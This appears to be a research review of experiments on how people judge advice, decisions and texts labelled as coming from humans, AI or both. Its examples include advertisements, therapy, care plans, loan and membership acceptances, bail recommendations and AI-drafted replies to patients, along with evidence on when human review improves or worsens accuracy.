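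Naming a professional as the sole author raised satisfaction, the amount people offered, interest in the products and the persuasiveness of the campaign messages. Naming ChatGPT-4 or either hybrid did not reliably raise satisfaction or the amount offered. Zhang and Gosline therefore describe the bias as "human favoritism" rather than aversion to AI. On this account, people give extra credit to a human who works alone but not to one who works with AI.

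The professionals' prestige doesn't seem to explain the extra credit. Partly informed readers also knew some of the writers came from a top firm, yet their satisfaction with the human texts averaged 4.80, slightly below the 4.93 of blind readers. This test isn't decisive, because partly informed readers couldn't be sure a professional had written what they were reading. The hybrids are better evidence, because readers who knew the same professionals had contributed to them didn't clearly rate them higher.

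The evidence that hybrids get no bonus is weaker than the evidence that a lone human gets one. When ChatGPT-4 had the final word, telling readers about both contributors raised satisfaction by 0.08 points, almost the same as the 0.09 for a lone professional. Only the first estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance, but it was also too uncertain to rule out a rise twice as large. Each person gave ten ratings, and someone who rates one text generously will probably do the same for the next, so all the estimates may be less certain than they appear.

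Even the human's bonus was smaller than the difference between the texts' blind scores. Adding the changes to those scores gives 5.02 for the professional alone and 5.24 for ChatGPT-4 alone. On these figures, a company that switched from AI text to human text so that it could truthfully name a human author would end up with slightly less satisfied readers.

Ratings may also understate how much people care about a human source. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but not when they only evaluated it. Zhang and Gosline's readers were evaluating texts for an imaginary business and had no stake in whether the products sold.

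ChatGPT-4 is now an old model, and both the quality of AI text and people's feelings about it may have changed since. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that newer AI advertisements beat human ones even after losing 21.2 percentage points for being recognisable as AI's work. Almost 30 percent of participants chose the AI's content knowing that AI had made it. A penalty of that size looks more like aversion than anything Zhang and Gosline found, so a hybrid label might have more to correct today, although the AI advertisements still won.

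Working with AI doesn't reliably make an advertisement more effective either. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) describes field experiments in which human-AI collaboration improved the text of advertisements but made the images slightly worse. The better text raised the click-through rate by an estimated 1 percent, but there was no overall difference in performance.

### What a second contributor signals

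Customers might take a second contributor as a sign of extra competence. This fits the chocolate experiment, because the chocolatier had a skill that participants thought the AI lacked. It also suggests why an expert might add little to an AI's laptop recommendation, since comparing memory and battery life doesn't require human taste. But it doesn't explain why participants were less willing to follow the hybrid than the AI alone, because a useless addition should leave ratings unchanged.

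A second contributor can also cast doubt on the first. If a man with 30 years of experience and many awards relies on AI, a shopper might wonder whether he is as good as he sounds. Patients may have reasoned similarly about the physicians in the experiments by Arkes and colleagues. In the laptop experiment, adding one sentence about AI to the expert's biography lowered his credibility from 5.91 to 5.46. But the same sentence did him no clear harm when he recommended a headset, although the same doubt should have arisen there.

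Another possibility is that naming two contributors makes it less clear who is responsible. A customer who regrets buying a laptop can blame a named expert, but may not know whom to blame if the expert's insights are "associated with" an AI. If so, a label should work better when it names the person who made the final decision, as it did with the chocolatier. Zhang and Gosline's results don't support this, since their readers knew who had the final word and still rated neither hybrid clearly higher. But responsibility matters less when readers are only grading a text. Neither they nor Mazzù and colleagues asked participants whom they would hold responsible, so the idea remains largely untested.

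Crediting AI alongside a human may also suggest that the human did less of the work. This would explain why readers rewarded a professional who wrote alone but not one who started from ChatGPT-4's draft. This impression should matter most when customers are paying for the human's own effort, as in psychotherapy.

Psychiatric News' *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI* reports a 2026 vignette experiment in which Shaw and Bell asked 201 adults from the general population how acceptable they found therapy with and without AI. Therapy without AI averaged 6.57 on a 1-to-7 scale. When the therapist openly used AI to help with the conversation, the average fell by 2.89 points for text therapy and by 3.09 for live online sessions. These drops are far larger than the differences for laptops or advertisements. The AI was helping with the conversation itself, where clients most want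 the therapist's own attention. Shaw and Bell didn't ask about AI that only transcribes notes, which might bother people less.

Participants rated secret use of AI even lower, at under 2 points for both kinds of therapy, although real clients could react that way only if they found out about it.

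## Assurances that a human oversees care plans and company decisions

A forecaster can move partway towards an algorithm's advice, but a loan applicant has to live with whatever the bank decides. Organisations that use algorithms for such decisions may still tell people that a human is involved. This assurance raised trust in a Japanese experiment on nursing care, but in an experiment on companies' decisions it didn't make up for customers' less favourable reaction to an algorithm.

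Results about advice may not carry over to people who are the subject of a decision. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, a review of research on trust in public services, describes a study of each situation. In the study of advice, by Kennedy and colleagues, people forecast world events and whether offenders would reoffend. They gave more weight to advice from algorithms than from humans, even experts, and gave an expert more weight if the expert had consulted an algorithm. In *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms*, by Gizem Yalcin and others, US residents trusted a human judge more than an algorithmic one and were less willing to take a case to court if an algorithm would judge it. People mainly need to be right when they predict a stranger's behaviour, but they may also want a judge to listen when their own case is before a court.

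### AI-aided care plans in Japan

In *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"* (2021), Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo describes an online experiment in which an AI helped create nursing care plans. Such a plan falls between advice and a decision, because staff can treat the AI's output as advice, but it also helps determine the care a person receives.

Aoki measured initial trust, the trust people have before any experience of the system. The experiment tested two statements a government might make to the public, one that humans were still involved in decisions and one about the AI's purposes. Respondents compared a plan prepared with AI's help with one prepared without it. The share who trusted the AI-aided plan more was higher among respondents who were told that humans were still involved.

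Stating the AI's purposes had no clear effect on trust, which suggests that the assurance of human involvement did not raise trust merely by being reassuring. In Aoki's earlier experiment on government chatbots, stating purposes could help a little when the purposes directly benefited citizens. People in that experiment also trusted chatbots less with questions about parental support than with questions about sorting waste or paying tax. Care planning is closer to parental support, so people may particularly want a human involved.

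A rise in the share of people who trusted the AI-aided plan more than the ordinary one doesn't necessarily mean that the assurance persuaded most people. If the share rose from 20 to 30 percent, to take invented figures, the assurance would have persuaded one person in ten, and 70 percent would still trust the AI-aided plan no more than the ordinary one. Many of those 70 percent might trust the two plans equally, which would be good enough for a care service that wanted to introduce the AI.

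Respondents were not told how well the humans checked the plans, or whether the humans wrote the plans or only approved them. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a later review, describes the assurance as telling people that humans kept control of the decisions, which suggests more than a quick approval.

Aoki concludes that the respondents had reservations about fully automated care planning. If so, some of those given no assurance probably imagined that the AI would decide alone. The assurance gave the other respondents new information about the process, and it was reasonable for them to trust the plan more, provided that the information was true and the humans did something useful.

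According to Rotterdam School of Management (2022), customers who aren't told who made a company's decision assume that a human did. An assurance of human involvement may therefore restore a belief that people held until the organisation mentioned its AI. An organisation that doesn't mention its AI benefits from that belief even if no human is involved in its decisions.

### Why an algorithm's acceptance is less welcome

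The research on companies concerns decisions already made. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies, with more than 5,000 participants in total, of how people react when a company accepts or rejects their application, for example for a loan or a membership. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that either an algorithm or an employee had made the decision, then asked what they thought of the company.

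People who were accepted thought less well of the company if an algorithm rather than a human had made the decision, but who decided mattered less to people who were rejected. Managers had predicted otherwise. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms* that companies often hesitate to use algorithms because they worry about how customers will take bad news.

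Yalcin and colleagues' explanation is about credit and blame. Suppose a golfer applies to join a country club. If the membership secretary accepts her, she can believe that the secretary read her application and thought she would be an asset to the club. If an algorithm accepts her, she may feel that she merely met the same criteria as everyone else who got in, which makes it harder for her to take credit.

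If the club rejects her, she would rather not conclude that she deserved it. She can decide that the secretary was a snob, or that the algorithm was too crude to detect her good qualities. Either excuse protects her self-esteem, so it matters less whether a person or an algorithm rejected her.

The participants didn't react as if an algorithm's approval were better proof of merit than a human's. Puntoni points out that they could have, since people generally expect algorithms to be more objective than humans.

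This mechanism resembles uniqueness neglect, since in both cases people dislike being treated as a number. But patients who worry about uniqueness neglect fear a wrong diagnosis, so evidence that the algorithm is accurate might reassure them. Such evidence would do little for the golfer, who got the answer she wanted and already believes it was correct.

### A monitor, a manager and a cartoon called Sam

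One of the ten studies tested whether human oversight would help. Williams and Puntoni, in *And Why It Matters for Business*, describe three versions of a company's evaluation process. In one, an algorithm worked alone; in another, a human was passively involved, perhaps just monitoring the algorithm's decisions; and in the third, a human was in charge. Participants reacted positively only to active human involvement. Rotterdam School of Management likewise reports that involving a human was not enough to offset the weaker reaction to acceptances if the algorithm still made the decision.

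Monitoring could have some effect even if it doesn't offset the weaker reaction. Suppose people rated the company 5.0 when an algorithm accepted them and 5.6 when a human did (these figures are also invented). A monitor who raised the lower rating to 5.1 would have helped slightly but left most of the gap. A company could reasonably ignore so small a gain, but the study is better evidence that monitoring falls short of a human decision than that it has no effect.

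Monitoring probably falls short because an employee who watches thousands of decisions forms no opinion of the golfer, so the golfer still can't take her acceptance as a sign that anybody thought well of her.

Williams and Puntoni recommend some active human involvement, and advise companies to make it clear to customers. The three versions don't fully support this recommendation. They show that having a human watch the algorithm is too little and that putting one in charge is enough, but none of them has an employee who reviews each of the algorithm's decisions and can overturn it. Companies most need to know about that middle case, because putting a human in charge of every application would undo much of the labour saving the algorithm was meant to bring.

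Giving the algorithm a human name and a cartoon face was a simpler remedy in another of the studies. Participants applied to a country club, and all were accepted by either a real person named Sam, a plain algorithm, or an algorithm named Sam with a cartoon face. Those accepted by the plain algorithm felt worse about the club, while those accepted by the cartoon Sam felt about as good about it as those accepted by the real one.

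A cartoon avatar closed a gap in ratings that a human monitor had not closed, although separate studies tested the two remedies and nobody compared them directly. The algorithm with the avatar also communicated more conversationally, which may have made applicants feel that someone was dealing with them personally. The monitor may have checked the decisions but had no contact with applicants. The avatar provided no human oversight, so a company could use one to improve its ratings without having anyone check its decisions.

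The same problem affects Williams and Puntoni's advice about staffing. They suggest that companies may not need humans to deliver bad news, because people react to rejections in much the same way whoever makes them, and that companies should use humans as often as possible for good news. This makes sense as a way to please customers, but a human who can correct mistakes is most useful to an applicant whom the algorithm has wrongly rejected. A company that kept its humans for acceptances would give rejections the least human scrutiny, and refusals, such as an insurer's denial of treatment, are the decisions that have led to legal disputes over whether a human really reviewed the case.

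### An official who decides what to do with an AI's warning

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested a more active human role. Their example was a system that Amsterdam has proposed, but not used, to rank reports of illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who rented out property to holidaymakers, then ran an experiment with 223 others.

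Participants in the experiment read about a property that someone had reported to the municipality. In the automated version, the AI evaluated the property, and the result determined whether the owner received a warning letter. In the hybrid version, the AI only flagged the property. A civil servant then evaluated the AI's output and used their own judgment to decide whether to send the letter. The civil servant was therefore an assisted expert, and a diagram and a worked example made this clear to participants.

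Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, integrity and benevolence (its goodwill towards the owner) higher when the civil servant was involved. The difference between the two versions accounted for 32 percent of the variation in perceived ability, 24 percent in integrity and 18 percent in benevolence. These effects are far larger than those Reis and colleagues found for labels on medical advice. The hybrid version also scored about 1.25 points higher for fairness on a seven-point scale.

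Nobody in the experiment read about a civil servant working without AI, so the experiment can't show whether mentioning the AI lowered the ratings. Even with a human in charge, participants tended to doubt that the decision-maker meant the owner well. On a scale from −3 to 3, benevolence averaged −0.49 for the hybrid version and −1.68 for the automated one. Participants may have had these doubts because the owner was getting a warning and couldn't take the matter to a different municipality.

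How the AI worked mattered much less. Participants read that it either applied rules or calculated a probability, and that it used either public records or camera footage. Neither difference had a reliable overall effect on perceived integrity, although almost all the interviewees had judged integrity by the basis for the decision. Similarly, Aoki's respondents cared more about the human's presence than about the reasons for using AI.

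Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the civil servant made such a difference because the AI only advised, whereas under supervision the AI decides and a human watches over it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and a human who supervised every decision. An earlier experiment by Yurrita and others also found no significant difference between full automation and a human who stepped in when the AI was unsure. The study of company monitoring is a third experiment in which a supervisor didn't clearly help.

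The pattern is suggestive, but the 2025 experiment also differed from the earlier ones in its methods. Participants answered questions about the decision-maker before they rated fairness, and being asked whether software has goodwill towards a property owner may have drawn their attention to the missing human. The experiment also had no version in which a civil servant only monitored the AI, so it can't show that having the civil servant decide made the difference.

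Yurrita and colleagues also propose that the civil servant made the process seem fairer by making the decision-maker seem more able and more principled. They estimate that this raised perceived fairness by 1.40 points through perceived ability and by 1.23 through perceived integrity. These can't be separate contributions, since they add up to 2.63, more than twice the total effect of 1.25. Participants who liked the arrangement probably rated it highly on everything, so it is hard to tell which belief came first.

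The result does not fit well with the idea that people want a human mainly so that they can take credit for good news. If that were so, people should care less about who decides when the news is bad, and every version of the story ended with a warning letter. The mismatch may be partly because participants read about someone else's property. The researchers chose this so that participants would not judge the process by whether they had won or lost, but it also meant that participants had no reason to protect their self-esteem by blaming whoever had decided.

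In the interviews, owners gave other reasons for wanting a human involved. Eight of the 21 thought that civil servants could correct the AI's errors. One said that someone had to check because databases can be out of date, so a house might appear under an old licence. Others expected a civil servant to understand the circumstances, or to give the owner a chance to argue. All of these require a human to do some work on the case itself. Only three owners showed interest in what humans had done earlier, when they built the system or chose its training data.

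Yurrita and colleagues warn that human intervention can amount to just confirming the algorithm's output, especially when officials struggle to interpret it. A municipality could truthfully say that a civil servant makes the final decision even if that person has agreed with the algorithm every time for a year.

### Trust before a decision and satisfaction after it

An assurance raised trust in care plans, but monitoring didn't repair the reaction to acceptances. This may be partly because the assurance was vague. Aoki's Japanese respondents could suppose that a human made the final decision about each plan, whereas the companies' applicants knew that the algorithm decided. If the respondents had read that a member of staff monitored the AI's plans, their trust might have risen less. An organisation whose reviewers do very little would then gain more trust by saying that humans are "in the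 loop" than by describing the reviewers' work.

It probably also mattered whether people knew the outcome. A care plan that nobody has written yet could turn out badly, and a human might catch the mistake. An applicant whom the company has just accepted no longer needs that protection. The applicant can still wonder how the acceptance reflects on them, but a person who only monitors the algorithm has not formed an opinion of them.

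The two experiments also measured different things, and both results could be true of the same person. The golfer might trust the club's algorithm more because an employee monitors it, and still be less pleased by its approval than by the secretary's. But self-regard can't be the only reason that monitoring fails, because supervision didn't clearly improve fairness ratings in the other two experiments either.

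The way the question was asked may also have favoured the care plans. Aoki asked people to compare a plan that involved AI with one that didn't, whereas each applicant to the companies heard about only one decision-maker. Side-by-side comparisons can favour a combination of human and algorithm, as they did in the experiments by Palmeira and Spassova. Yurrita and colleagues describe a similar result by Nagtegaal, in which people preferred a human with an algorithm to a human alone for complex tasks, but only when they saw both options.

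One experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could tell loan applicants that an algorithm decides alone, that an employee monitors the algorithm, or that an employee decides after reading the algorithm's assessment. They could measure applicants' trust in the process before announcing the decision and their opinion of the bank afterwards. If monitoring raised trust beforehand but did not improve accepted applicants' opinion of the bank, the timing and choice of measure would explain much of the conflict. If monitoring had little effect on either measure, but having an employee decide improved both, the human's role would be the better explanation.

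## An experiment in which human adjustment raised uptake and lowered accuracy

The property owners in Amsterdam wanted a civil servant involved partly because a human could correct the AI's errors. Ratings of trust and fairness can't show whether humans do correct them. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), participants chose an algorithm somewhat more often when they could adjust its predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions slightly less accurate.

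### Predicting maths scores

The 292 participants, most of them students in Zurich, predicted how well 20 American high school students had done in a nationwide maths test. They gave each prediction as a percentile, the percentage of test-takers the student had outperformed. For each student they saw nine facts, such as the family's socio-economic status, the student's favourite subject and how many of the student's friends were not going to college. They could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for accurate predictions, but they didn't learn the correct answers during the task.

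Before each block of five students, participants chose to receive predictions from either a statistical model or another person who had done the task earlier. They knew that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers had also selected human predictions that were within two percentiles of the model's, so a preference for the model couldn't reflect better advice.

Sele and Chugunova randomly assigned 108 participants to delegate the task completely, so that the chosen source's prediction counted as their own. The other 184 saw the prediction already filled in and could submit it or change it by any amount. When the prediction came from the model, these participants acted as the algorithm's human reviewers.

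### How reliable the increase in uptake is

Participants who delegated chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time, and those who could adjust the predictions chose it 7 percentage points more often. Sele and Chugunova report a p-value of 0.01 for the increase, so a gap this large would appear by chance in about one in a hundred experiments if adjustment made no difference.

That figure probably overstates the certainty, because one person's four choices are likely to be alike. If all 1,168 choices had been independent, the standard error of the difference would have been

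√(0.66 × 0.34 / 432 + 0.73 × 0.27 / 736) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 points. An increase of 7 points is 2.5 times as large, which gives a p-value of about 0.01, the same as the published one. At the other extreme, if everyone had made the same choice all four times, there would in effect have been only 292 choices, and the p-value would have been about 0.2. A correlation of just over 0.2 between one person's choices is enough to push it above the usual threshold of 0.05. The real correlation may well have been higher, because the increase came largely from people who chose the algorithm every time.

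Unlike the other group, participants who could adjust the predictions also knew that they had a 40 percent chance of getting the source they had not chosen, so their choice mattered less.

The increase is still plausible, because it persisted when the researchers controlled for demographics and it fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people are more willing to use an algorithm they can modify. The evidence for a general preference for the algorithm is much stronger, since 66 percent would be reliably above half even if each person counted only once.

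### How accuracy fell

The predictions were off by 17.4 percentiles on average when participants delegated and by 18.0 when they could make adjustments. The difference is small (p = 0.04), and because everyone judged the same 20 students, another set of students might have given a different result. But there was no sign of the improvement expected from human review.

Participants changed 63 percent of the predictions, although leaving the filled-in number alone would have been easier. But they did not focus on the worst predictions. Sele and Chugunova classed the worst quarter, those wrong by at least 26 percentiles, as large errors. Participants adjusted 60 percent of these predictions, compared with 64 percent of the others. When they made a change, they moved the worst predictions by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3.

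An invented example with two students shows how such changes can raise the average error. Suppose the model predicts the 50th percentile for both, but Anna's actual percentile is the 55th and Ben's is the 80th. The model is wrong by 5 and 30, or 17.5 on average. A participant notices that Anna's favourite subject is maths and raises her prediction by 11, to 61. Nothing in Ben's profile stands out, so the participant leaves his at 50. The errors are now 6 and 30, or 18 on average. The participant moved Anna's prediction in the right direction but too far, and left Ben's much larger error uncorrected.

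The participants could hardly have known that the model was wrong about Ben. They had the same nine facts as the model, and a large error usually means that a student did much better or worse than those facts would suggest. Reading the facts more carefully wouldn't have helped much. A teacher who had marked Ben's homework might have caught the mistake. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that experts might make better adjustments, but they also cite evidence that experts rely too little on algorithms.

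Participants were as likely to change the model's predictions as a person's, but they made slightly smaller changes to the model's. The researchers regard this as a sign of automation bias. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a summary for an Oxford law blog, Sele and Chugunova incorrectly say that participants were less likely to adjust the algorithm's predictions.

Being able to make changes also raised participants' confidence in their final predictions, from 41 to 48 out of 100, even though those predictions were slightly worse. Participants gave an average answer of 75 when asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

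The students in this experiment were themselves the human in the loop, so it shows how taking part affects a person's choices and accuracy, but not how people respond to a label about someone else's involvement. The accuracy result is still relevant to such labels, because the analyst they mention could make the same mistakes as the students.

### Comparing the combination with the better of the two

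Whether human involvement improves accuracy depends on what it is compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

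Much depended on which one that was. When humans were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by an average of 0.46 standard deviations over the humans. When the AI was better, adding a human cost 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single set of experiments, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
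|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. For the pair to do better than either the human or the AI alone, the human has to know when to follow the AI and when to ignore it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at making this judgment. For example, someone who knows birds can tell when the AI has confused two species, but someone who can barely recognise a fake review has no good basis for overruling an AI that usually recognises them.

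Participants in the experiments by Cillo and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues expected a human and an AI together to be more accurate than either alone. In experiments that measured accuracy, the combination was on average no more accurate than the better of the two. This is a problem for organisations that use hybrid labels, because a company whose algorithm is already better than its staff will usually lose accuracy by letting them overrule it, even if customers take staff involvement as a sign of quality.

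The results behind this average varied widely, however, and most of the experiments used decision tasks, which involved choosing from a fixed set of options. In tasks such as writing text or making images, the human and algorithm together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.19 standard deviations. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between these tasks and decision tasks was reliable.

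Better AI has not removed the gap. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the earlier analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the first one. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. They did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed that comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. The results closely match the earlier analysis, though, so such errors are unlikely to explain the pattern.

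Combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. For example, the shop owner's analyst might estimate the effect of a new competitor and leave the seasonal pattern to the algorithm. The researchers warn that this is only a correlation, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### Bail hearings in Wisconsin

Algorithms are not always better than the people who use them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a field experiment on bail in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit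 a new crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

The researchers had a recommendation calculated for all 1,891 cases but showed it to the judge in only about half, chosen at random. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70 percent of the cases where the judge hadn't seen it and in 75.5 percent of those where the judge had. The recommendation therefore had some influence, but this doesn't mean it improved the decisions.

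Measuring improvement is difficult because nobody can observe what a person who had to post bail would have done on a signature bond. Randomisation helps because it should make the share of people who would stay out of trouble if released about the same in the groups with and without the recommendation. If the judge releases more of these people in one group, the judge is imposing unnecessary bail on fewer people in that group.

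Imai, one of the researchers, gave the counts for new crimes in slides for a 2025 talk:

| | Judge alone (943 cases) | Judge with recommendation (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Released, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |

With the recommendation, unnecessary bail was 0.7 percentage points less common and releases followed by a new crime were 1.1 points less common. That is about 1.7 fewer mistakes per hundred cases in total, which could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement on any outcome. But these raw counts are compatible with a range from about nine fewer mistakes per hundred to about five more, so they don't rule out a useful benefit.

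The algorithm never set bail alone, so the researchers calculated limits on how well it could have done. It recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge imposed cash bail in 25 percent when deciding without its help. Following every recommendation would have substantially increased unnecessary bail without clearly reducing the number of releases followed by a new crime.

Whether that makes the algorithm worse overall depends on how bad each mistake is. For new crimes, the judge was reliably better if one unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a crime. Below that ratio, neither was reliably better at any weighting the researchers tried. For new violent crimes, which are rarer, Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in a longer 2024 version of the paper that the judge was better even if unnecessary bail is only 0.35 times as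 bad.

The judge may have done better because of extra information. A judge can read the police officer's account of the arrest and hear from the defence about the person's job and family, none of which goes into the scores. The students in Zurich had no information that the model lacked. Llama 3, a language model that the researchers also tried, was harsher than the judge too, perhaps because it received only the facts that go into the algorithm. A current model that could read the whole file might do much better.

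A judge's extra information doesn't guarantee better decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang also studied bail in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* and found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random. The Dane County results are also interim, covering one county and about 40 percent of the trial's cases. Judges and algorithms both vary in quality, so an organisation can't know whether its own staff or its algorithm is better without measuring both.

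### Collecting the two judgments independently

In all these arrangements the human sees the algorithm's answer before giving a final one, and it can be hard to tell whether the human formed an opinion at all. Officials in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. It shows its assessment first, then offers buttons to confirm or modify it. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, users agree with the program 96.8 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of the prisoners it flags go on to reoffend. Similarly, doctors who approve messages drafted by AI often fail to correct the drafts.

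Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure that keeps the judgments separate. They call it a hybrid confirmation tree, and it works like this for a yes-or-no question:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case.
3. If they agree, their answer is final.
4. If they disagree, another person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

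Suppose a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless, but the AI classifies it as cancerous. Usually, the dermatologist sees the AI's answer and decides whether to change the diagnosis. In the confirmation tree, a colleague examines the mole afresh and makes the final diagnosis.

The researchers simulated the procedure on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgments on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with the answers of every possible pair of people who had judged the case unaided, and calculated how often the procedure would have been right. They compared this with how often people had been right after seeing the AI's advice.

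The confirmation tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 points. Explaining the AI's advice to people didn't usually close the gap. In 16 comparisons with explained advice, the tree was better in 11, about equal in two and worse in three.

The advantage comes from what happens when a person and the AI disagree, as they did in about a third of cases. These figures show how often the final answer was then right:

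| | Person who sees the AI's advice | Independent tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who had made up their minds tended to stick to their answer whether or not the AI was right. That protected them from its mistakes but also wasted much of its good advice. The tie-breaker had no earlier answer to defend. Overall, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. Since the AI was right in 77 percent of cases, the gains outweighed the losses:

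0.77 × 10.4 − 0.23 × 11.9 ≈ 5.3 points

which is close to the 4.45 points that the researchers estimated directly.

If people and the AI make their mistakes independently, simple arithmetic gives the accuracy of the tree. Write H for the chance that a person is right and A for the chance that the AI is right. The final answer is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is and the tie-breaker sides with that one:

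accuracy = H × A + H × (1 − A) × H + (1 − H) × A × H

If people are right 75 percent of the time and an AI is right 80 percent of the time, this gives an accuracy of 0.60 + 0.11 + 0.15 = 0.86, which is better than either alone. Real gains are likely to be smaller because cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too, which is why tie-breakers were right only 47 percent of the time when the AI was wrong.

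The procedure can't make up for people's poor accuracy at a task. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent. The formula gives about 69 percent, far below the AI's accuracy alone. All three comparisons in which explained advice beat the tree came from this task. Anyone using the tree still needs to know whether people are good enough at the task to be worth including.

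The tree also uses more human labour. It needed a tie-breaker in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, while advised people worked alone. Some of its advantage may therefore come from having another person, and a fairer test would also give advised people a colleague for difficult cases. The advantage depends heavily on the tie-breaker's accuracy. Among the least accurate third of people, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points when the tie-breaker was from the most accurate third, but did slightly worse than AI advice when the tie-breaker was as weak as they were. A hospital could have junior doctors judge every case and save its best specialists for the disagreements.

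People might also behave differently in a live setting. A tie-breaker who is called in only for disputed cases will know that each one is difficult, which the people in these datasets did not know.

The procedure also lets an organisation say truthfully that a human assessed the case, because at least one person always reaches the final answer without having seen the AI's. The record of disagreements shows how often the human's judgment differed. However, somebody has to work through every case from the beginning.

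## Patient messages drafted by AI and sent by a doctor

Clinicians can spend 50 minutes a day on electronic messages from patients, more than a third of it outside working hours, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians have little time to write their own reply and then compare it with an AI's. Many hospitals have therefore adopted software that drafts a reply for a clinician to edit. The patient then receives an algorithm's reply that a clinician has reviewed, and some hospitals disclose this in a label. Different research teams have studied the label and the review.

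### How the software produces a draft

Patients send these messages through a portal, a secure website linked to their medical record. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues describe how drafting worked in 2024 at a university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, which uses record software from the American company Epic:

1. The patient sends a question.
2. A language model sorts it into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork.
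3. The software combines the instructions for that category with the question and with details from the record, such as the patient's age, allergies and medicines.
4. A stronger model, GPT-4, writes a draft.
5. The clinician sees the question and the draft, and chooses whether to start from the draft or from a blank page.
6. The clinician finishes the reply and sends it.

The software didn't let clinicians send a draft immediately, and the hospital required them to review it. But a clinician can meet that requirement by glancing at the text.

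The University of California San Diego's health system began using AI-drafted messages in 2023 and decided to tell patients. *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (2025), an article about that decision, reports that hundreds of other institutions have since adopted the same tool without clear guidelines on disclosure. San Diego's notice says that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" a named physician. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*, the committee responsible debated whether patients needed to know, since clinicians already use other shortcuts and mentioning AI might worry patients.

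### What patients at Duke preferred

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether patients mind messages drafted by AI in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. In late 2023 they invited 2,511 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System, in North Carolina, to take three surveys over three weeks, and 1,455 responded.

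Each survey showed an invented patient's message and a reply. The researchers varied three things:

- **Topic:** a prescription refill, a side effect of a medicine, or a possible cancer on a scan.
- **Author:** physicians or GPT-3.5.
- **Disclosure:** a statement that the clinician had written the reply, a statement that AI had written it, or no statement.

This made 18 combinations (3 × 2 × 3). Some of the disclosures were false, so the researchers could separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

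Participants preferred the AI's text to the physicians'. On a five-point scale, they rated their satisfaction 0.30 points higher and their feeling of being cared for 0.43 points higher. But satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when the disclosure named AI than when it named the clinician, and 0.09 points lower than when there was no disclosure.

Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the label depended on who had really written the text, so the two effects can be added. A truthfully labeled AI reply would then score about 0.30 − 0.13 = 0.17 points higher than a truthfully labeled physician reply. On these figures, patients would be slightly more satisfied if a hospital switched to AI drafts and disclosed it.

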